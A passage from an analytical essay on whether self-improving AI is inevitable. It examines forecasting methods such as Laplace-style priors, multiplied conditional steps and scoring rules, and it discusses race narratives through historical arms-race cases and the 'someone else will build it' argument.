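A catastrophe, too, counts only if its effect is permanent. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that would leave survivors but permanently prevent them from rebuilding civilisation. A nuclear war might therefore only delay self-improving AI. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the present century. Spread evenly over time, Leslie's figure is about 0.07% a year and Rees's about 0.7%. Replacing 0.2% with these rates changes the chance that self-improving AI ever arrives to 85% using Leslie's figure and 71% using Rees's. Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

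The rates also depend on one another. Governments are more likely to consider a ban if they think self-improving AI is close, so the arrival rate and the ban rate could rise together. A forecaster who raises only the arrival rate after a year of rapid progress will become too confident that self-improving AI will arrive.

A long enough wait should also make people doubt even a prediction with no date. If self-improving AI had not arrived by 2100, and there had been no lasting ban or catastrophe, a forecaster who started with the numbers above should lower the chance that the technology is feasible from 95% to about 67%.

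### Estimating from a record of failure

The 3% arrival rate was an assumption. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate such a rate without judging how close researchers are to success. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived.

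He started with a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of the last N days, what is the chance that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace's answer was (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). By the end of 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the same rule gives a 65/66 chance of another year without it. Continuing the calculation to 2036 gives a 20% chance of AGI by then.

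Davidson rejected this result because Laplace's rule treats success and failure as equally likely before anyone has tried. The rule implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The second figure also depends on how the forecaster divides up time, and rises to 99% if each month counts as a separate attempt.

He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower starting chance, 1/N. In the version he preferred, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is:

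1 ÷ (N + n)

He chose the starting chance by comparing AGI with three groups of past cases and with other technologies still under development. Scientific fields often achieve ambitious goals, and the 11 successes he listed took a median of 75 years, but his list leaves out the fields that failed. Inventions that transform work and society are rare, which suggested a starting chance below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. He also checked that his method wouldn't predict an absurd number of breakthroughs when applied to every ambitious technology researchers were working on in 2020. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on about 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

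With a starting chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries shouldn't be surprised that it has taken decades. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, explains the model as a series of trials that each succeed or fail. A trial can be a year, or a fixed percentage increase in either the total work researchers have done or the computing power they use. Both have grown quickly, so many more trials fit into the same period, and the chance by 2036 rises to 8% when trials are defined by research and 15% when they are defined by computing power.

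Davidson combined these versions and added a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1–18% and 5–35%. His figure for 2100 is a quarter of the 80% that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave in 2026. The main reason for the gap is probably that he deliberately ignored what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He presented his numbers as a starting point for people to adjust with such evidence. He has since worked on that evidence, including the estimates of r. His staff page at Forethought lists a September 2026 article arguing that shortages of data will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

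In his model, the chance of success on each trial, 1 ÷ (N + n), falls so slowly that the total chance still approaches 100% if AGI is possible. But with a starting chance of 1/300 and one trial a year, the total chance doesn't reach 50% until the 2380s. So two people could both accept that AGI will come eventually and still disagree by centuries about when.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to build a forecast is to list all the events that have to happen and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest. They forecast AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each step assuming that the steps listed before it succeed.

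| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and electricity production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
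| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders both thought AGI was likely in the long run, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. Their estimate surprised them and was far below the contest judges' estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45%.

Their definition explains part of the difference. AI that automates AI research needs no robots and could be valuable even if it cost much more than $25 an hour. If only the algorithms and the five possible derailments mattered, their numbers would give a probability of 23%.

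Eliezer Yudkowsky had already criticized this way of forecasting in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to just under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied that Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and he won the nomination.

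Yudkowsky's most important objection is that success at one stage should raise a forecaster's estimate for the next. Suppose a project has five steps and is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if the project is easy and 30% if it is hard, so the average is 60%. Multiplying five of these averages together gives 8%. But the project's chance of success is actually 30%, because an easy project has a 59% chance of passing all five steps (0.9⁵) and a hard one has almost none. After four successes, the project is almost certainly easy, so the fifth step has an 89% chance of success rather than 60%. People can know this rule and still adjust too little, because imagining four surprising successes is less persuasive than seeing them.

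Forecasters can also overlook alternative routes to an outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to make the sixth unnecessary. People also tend to choose middling probabilities when they are unsure, so listing more steps lowers the final estimate. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, while ten steps at 95% multiply to 60%. Yudkowsky concluded that the method is "doomed" and that nobody should use it.

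Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections and agreed that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answered that their steps were general enough to cover different routes, and that their estimates already took earlier successes into account. For example, their 46% estimate for enough chips and electricity would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. They thought success also made some steps harder, because they expected a world on the verge of AGI to have more regulation and a greater risk of war.

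*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) defends the method more generally. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death could be revived an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had wanted a higher answer than he got. He also pointed out that two examples can't show that a method usually fails. Companies successfully use this one to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product.

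Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so the disagreement is about whether people can estimate them well. A company can measure how many customers drop out at each step, but nobody has comparable data for estimating whether countries would build enough power stations after AGI is invented. The list still helps show where people disagree. A reader who thinks AGI will be cheap to run can replace the 16% with 80%, which raises the final answer to 2%, and then see which other steps would have to change.

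Arguments for inevitability can make the opposite mistake, treating attempts as independent when they aren't. Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, and other writers point to the many companies and countries that are trying. Ten independent attempts with a 30% chance each would give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, such as that today's methods can be extended to the whole of AI research, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being false, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be higher than 50%.

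### The price of a wrong 99%

A forecaster who says 99% expects to be wrong one time in a hundred. Proper scoring rules penalize a forecast more the less probability it gave to what happened. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the result, while the logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to the result.

| Forecast that something will happen | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't |
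|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The Brier and log scores treat extreme forecasts very differently. Under the log score, moving from 90% to 99% improves a forecaster's score by about 0.1 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The move therefore improves the average score only for someone who would be right at least 24 times for every miss. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that the Brier score penalizes a small error in a probability equally wherever it occurs, while the log score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% most. The formula for the log score implies that the penalty for the same small error is about 25 times as large when the true probability is 99% as when it is 50%.

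*The problem with the Brier score* gives a case where the Brier score seems to favor the wrong forecaster. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and one person says 0% while another says 25%. The average Brier penalty is 0.100 for the first person and about 0.113 for the second, so the person who called the event impossible gets the better score. The log score would give that person an infinite penalty if the event happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for self-improving AI, because 0.4% and 4% could justify very different amounts of preparation.

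AI's gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad shows how Brier and log scores differ. The persuasion tournament's superforecasters had given that result a probability of 2.3%, and its experts 8.6%. Their Brier penalties are fairly close, at 0.95 and 0.84, but their log penalties are 3.8 and 2.5. A single miss like this can outweigh many small successes.

Neither rule can score a claim with no date. A person who says that self-improving AI is 99.9% certain to arrive eventually will never receive a penalty, because there is always more time for it to arrive. People make the claim most often in this undated form.

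### Could the argument itself be wrong?

When an expert calculates a probability, the result is correct only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for mistakes. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

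One example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster. The collider may well be safe, but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a probability that small.

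Mistakes can enter a forecast through the background theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Arguments about the future of AI are probably less reliable than any of these, because nobody can test them against many past cases.

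The same correction lowers very high probabilities. An argument might make self-improving AI 99.9% certain but have a 10% chance of being flawed. If the odds would be even without the argument, the overall probability is about 95%. Even if a sound argument would make arrival completely certain, a forecaster could be 99% confident only if the chance of a flaw were 2% or less. Kahn and Wiener apparently expected more than four-fifths of their innovations to arrive by 2000, and fewer than half did. That record makes it hard to justify 98% confidence in any single argument about the next century.

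Moderate estimates change much less. If there is the same 10% chance of a flaw, and a flaw would make the probability 50%, the 81% in the worked example falls to 78%. But the 0.4% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rises to 2.9%, about seven times their figure, if their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and a flaw would make the probability 25%, roughly the middle of the judges' range.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion justify more confidence in it, because they are unlikely to fail together. Chalmers's arguments from brain emulation and from evolution both support the view that human-level AI is possible, and a mistake about how to copy neurons wouldn't affect the argument from evolution. The popular claim's premise that refusal will fail lacks such independent support. Most defences of it rely on competition, so an error about competition would weaken all of those defences.

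### Exceptions that empty the claim

Forecasters can also gain confidence by adding exceptions. With the numbers from the worked example, the chance that the claim is true rises each time:

| Claim | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| Self-improving AI will arrive | 81% |
| ...unless a catastrophe prevents it | 86% |
| ...unless a catastrophe or a lasting ban prevents it | 95% |
| ...unless a catastrophe or a lasting ban prevents it, or it is impossible | 100% |

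The last version is certain because it excludes everything that could make it false. *Fallacies of generalization* (fallacies.online) calls this an overwhelming exception. Few people would make such an empty claim openly, but "absent catastrophe" can be read so broadly that it has much the same effect.

Most people would call a nuclear war that killed billions a catastrophe. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan that stopped most of the world's production of AI chips might count too, and so might a depression that halved investment in data centres. Someone whose prediction of self-improving AI by 2040 had failed could blame the invasion or the depression, although either would probably only delay the research.

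Bostrom defines an existential disaster as one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. A person who thinks humanity can't reach its potential without superintelligence could say that a permanent ban on it meets the second condition. The forecast "It will come unless there is an existential catastrophe" would then make an exception for a ban as well as for war. That forecast wouldn't help a government judge whether a treaty could work, which is one of the main points in dispute.

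### Wording a forecast that can fail

Muehlhauser's collection of old forecasts shows that a prediction needs precise terms to be testable. A 1972 forecast said that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so anyone can see that the forecast was about 10 parts per million too high. In 1964, forecasters predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this could have come true in different decades as the internet grew, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

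"AI will improve itself" is as vague as "wide access", since some people already think AI does so. A version that somebody could check might read:

We give a 57% probability to the following forecast. By the end of 2060, an organisation will have publicly demonstrated an AI system that beats the best system from three years earlier on tests chosen in advance. People will have supplied money, chips and electricity for the new system but done none of the research. The forecast is void if a disaster kills more than a tenth of the world's population within any ten-year period before then. If a law or treaty prevents the work, the forecast counts as wrong.

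The 57% comes from the worked example. The wording specifies how much of the research AI must do, so a company whose engineers still choose the experiments wouldn't qualify. It requires a public demonstration because nobody could check a secret project. The exception has a threshold so that nobody can cite just any recession or chip shortage as an excuse afterwards. A ban counts against the forecast because the popular claim is that deliberate refusal won't succeed.

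Some questions would still need a judge, such as whether an engineer who approved a list of experiments had done any research. Muehlhauser notes that a human judge can make almost any vague forecast precise, though this is often prohibitively expensive. The forecast also doesn't cover whether each new system will arrive faster than the one before, so an intelligence explosion needs a separate forecast, for example that three successive generations will each take less time than the last on a fixed number of chips.

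People who care only about the long run can still give probabilities for several dates. The worked example implies 11% by 2030, 32% by 2040, 57% by 2060 and 75% by 2100, so a reader could start checking it within four years. Bostrom asks skeptics whether they doubt that a technology is possible or only that it will come soon, and whether they would still say "never" if given 200 or 10,000 years. Believers can likewise say how long a wait, or what result from AI research, would make them lower their estimate.

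## Does believing in inevitability help to bring it about?

In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who later studied multiple discoveries, described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a bank run, in which a sound bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will and rush to take out their money.

A forecast of self-improving AI could work in the same way. Suppose ten companies could try to automate AI research, and each will spend heavily if, and only if, it expects at least five of the others to. If they all believe a forecast that all ten will spend heavily, they all will, but a forecast that none will would also come true if they all believed it. So the success of either forecast wouldn't show that the other outcome was impossible.

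Expecting rivals to invest changes what a company does only under certain incentives. If each company would gain by investing whatever the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, they would all invest regardless of the forecast. In a trust dilemma, each would hold back if it expected the others to, so beliefs about rivals decide the outcome. Anyone who blames a race on rhetoric is therefore assuming that the incentives alone wouldn't have caused it. A forecast could still attract investors by persuading them that the technology is feasible, but it can't make an impossible technology possible. Physicists' confidence in the 1950s, for example, didn't produce fusion power.

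Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. They think admitting how uncertain the forecast is would give governments and companies more room to choose. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how strong the effect is. Predicting an outcome can also make it less likely. Amodei expects very powerful AI soon, which is one of his reasons for asking Congress to slow it down.

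### The story of a race with China

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of being in one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. They accepted that the talk had some basis, since China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their work and argues that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is real or "a mere narrative".

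Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote for Transformer, explains why. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the defence contractor Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

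The article's evidence about Chinese policy is more useful than its evidence about American motives. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The government hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. But its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build it. These companies have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu, one of them, had raised about $2 billion before its shares began trading, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

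*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, the story of a race with China is misleading, but self-improving AI could still be inevitable, because a race within one country would be enough.

There is little direct evidence that American talk of an AI race is making China race. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is how a self-fulfilling forecast would work, but it is one person's remark. On the American side, Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A collection of essays from Cambridge's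 Bennett School (2026) warns that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. But nobody can observe what China would have done if Americans had talked differently, and the talk of a race didn't stop the two governments from agreeing to discuss AI in September 2026.

### The German bomb

Historical cases are clearer because historians can now compare what leaders feared with what their rivals were doing. Szilard opposed nuclear weapons for decades after the Second World War, yet he had urged the United States to build them. *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who explained that Szilard believed he was racing Hitler. German scientists had been the first to split uranium, so there seemed to be no reason why anyone else should overtake them.

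Germany's project turned out to be small. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war and handed the research to a civilian body. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the work with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who didn't order a crash programme. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project two months later.

American leaders didn't know this. By early 1944 British intelligence believed that the Germans were doing only small-scale research, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wouldn't rely on that assessment. In November 1944 an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose no longer applied, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United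 States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August.

Better information in 1942 might have changed the decision, since fear of Germany was the main reason for the project. When that information came in late 1944, it was too late. The United States had already built enormous factories and was still fighting Japan, and Groves later testified that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy almost from the start.

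The American effort also helped to create a real competitor. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He guessed that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies later confirmed his guess. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. It might have built one anyway, but probably not as soon.

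### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. The next year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by about 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages, but in 1961 he had about four missiles ready to launch.

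President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from spy flights, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. By September, with better satellite photographs, the official estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25.

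The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead contributed to an arms race, and correcting it didn't reverse the build-up. Kennedy had sped up the missile programmes in the spring, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that McNamara didn't think Congress would accept fewer. The Soviet Union then built more than 1,000 long-range missiles of its own by about 1970.

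*Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) discusses both cases. Belfield and Ruhl report that officials sidelined the US Army and Navy's doubts about the missile gap, and that Ellsberg later called his involvement the greatest mistake of his life. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed the weapons, but the events of 1961 suggest that it would have had to arrive before the programmes gained political support. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up poorly matched to the dangers a country faces.

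Two exaggerated threats don't show that threats are usually exaggerated. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic test would most likely take place in mid-1953, but it took place that August. A decision can also be reasonable even if the fear behind it proves false. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and even a small chance of Hitler having the only one was a strong reason to act, though it was a weaker reason to continue after November 1944.

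### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Barnett and colleagues defend their work at Mechanize by arguing that machines able to replace human workers will come anyway, so "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Whether that is true depends on how much difference one developer makes, which is a separate question from whether it morally excuses taking part.

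Suppose five developers are working independently, and each would take ten years on average alone, with a chance of success that stays constant over time. The average wait for the first success is then two years (10 ÷ 5). If one developer refuses to continue, the average wait rises to two and a half years (10 ÷ 4), a delay of six months. If only one of that developer's thousand equally useful engineers refuses, the average delay is just a few hours.

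The true delay could be shorter, because investors and staff might move to the other four developers. It could be much longer if the leader is the one that stops. Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky", meaning that rivals rapidly copy it. A company six months behind the leader might have got there by copying, so if the leader stopped, that company could need more than six months to take its place.

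Drago argues that talented people are hard to replace. He cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and had to raise the offer to about $1.5 billion. But the amount Meta would pay for an advantage over other companies doesn't show how much later AI would arrive without him.

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised the moral question with the case of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to get him a job developing them and points out that if George refuses, a keener chemist will take it. If only the results matter, George should accept and work slowly. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons. Researchers who join an AI company hoping to make it more careful are in roughly George's position. Mechanize is closer to the keener chemist, since it openly wants to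 speed things up.

Each of the five developers can also truthfully say that the other four would have built the technology anyway. If that excuse removes all responsibility, then, strangely, nobody is responsible for something the five did together and could have agreed not to do. Mechanize assumes that such agreements will always fail, but people's ability to coordinate could improve along with their technology.

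Drago holds that people remain morally responsible for their choices whatever their incentives. He also quotes an earlier estimate by Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, of about a one-in-three chance that automation will push wages below subsistence level within 20 years. If that danger is serious, even a short delay could be valuable by giving governments time to prepare. Barnett and his colleagues answer that the benefits, such as cures for disease, will probably far outweigh the harms, and Mechanize argues in a later essay that redistribution would spread the wealth widely. That is a better defence than inevitability, which is unnecessary if full automation is good and, if it is bad, doesn't excuse causing harm sooner than others would have.

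Drago calls inevitability the determinists' "most effective recruiting tactic" and compares them to Karl Marx, who considered revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. In Drago's view, people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything. This is only partly right, because someone who believes a technology will come eventually can still have reason to work to get it sooner, or to profit from being first. It is inconsistent, though, to say that human choices make no difference to the timing while recruiting people to change it.

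The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that a convenient forecast can still be true. A shopkeeper who sells umbrellas may be right that it's going to rain. His interest is a reason not to take his word for it, since he might predict rain on a dry day too, but clouds are still evidence of rain when he points them out. The same applies to Drago, whose company builds AI to help people rather than replace them and would gain if readers believed that full automation was avoidable.

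### Do people give up when an outcome seems certain?

MIT Technology Review's 1998 essay on inevitability warned that citizens might stop taking part in decisions about technology because they saw no point in fighting the inevitable. Psychologists have tested similar ideas, though none of the following experiments concerned AI.

Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay and two colleagues gave 288 people different information about who was likely to win. Both Democrats and Republicans found a candidate more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, but people with no party preference did not. In a second study, 203 students similarly adjusted their opinions of a change in tuition fees. People who care about an outcome may therefore start to approve of it once they expect it.

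Later work suggests this depends on how certain the outcome seems. In experiments that Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons published in 2012, people who read that a restriction, such as a lower speed limit, was sure to take effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while people who read that there was a small chance it wouldn't take effect viewed it less favourably. If the same is true of AI, calling self-improving AI certain might make people accept it, but calling it very likely might make them resist it.

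Laurin later found that San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably in the days just after it began than in the days just before. Much of the acceptance came only once the ban was in effect, even though people had known it was coming.

Certainty of winning can also make supporters do less. In experiments on election forecasts, Sean Westwood and two colleagues found that showing people a candidate's probability of victory made them more certain of the result and less likely to vote. Supporters of an "inevitable" technology might do less too, though investors hoping to be first have a stronger reason to keep investing than voters have to vote.

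In the earlier worked example, if companies' belief in a race raises the yearly chance of self-improving AI from 3% to 4%, the chance that it arrives by 2040 rises from 32% to 39%, but the chance that it ever arrives rises only from 81% to 84%. If citizens' resignation instead cuts the yearly chance of a permanent ban to a tenth, the figure for 2040 hardly changes, but the chance that the technology ever arrives rises from 81% to 88%. With these numbers, belief in inevitability raises the chance that self-improving AI ever arrives more by discouraging people who might have stopped it than by hurrying those who are building it.
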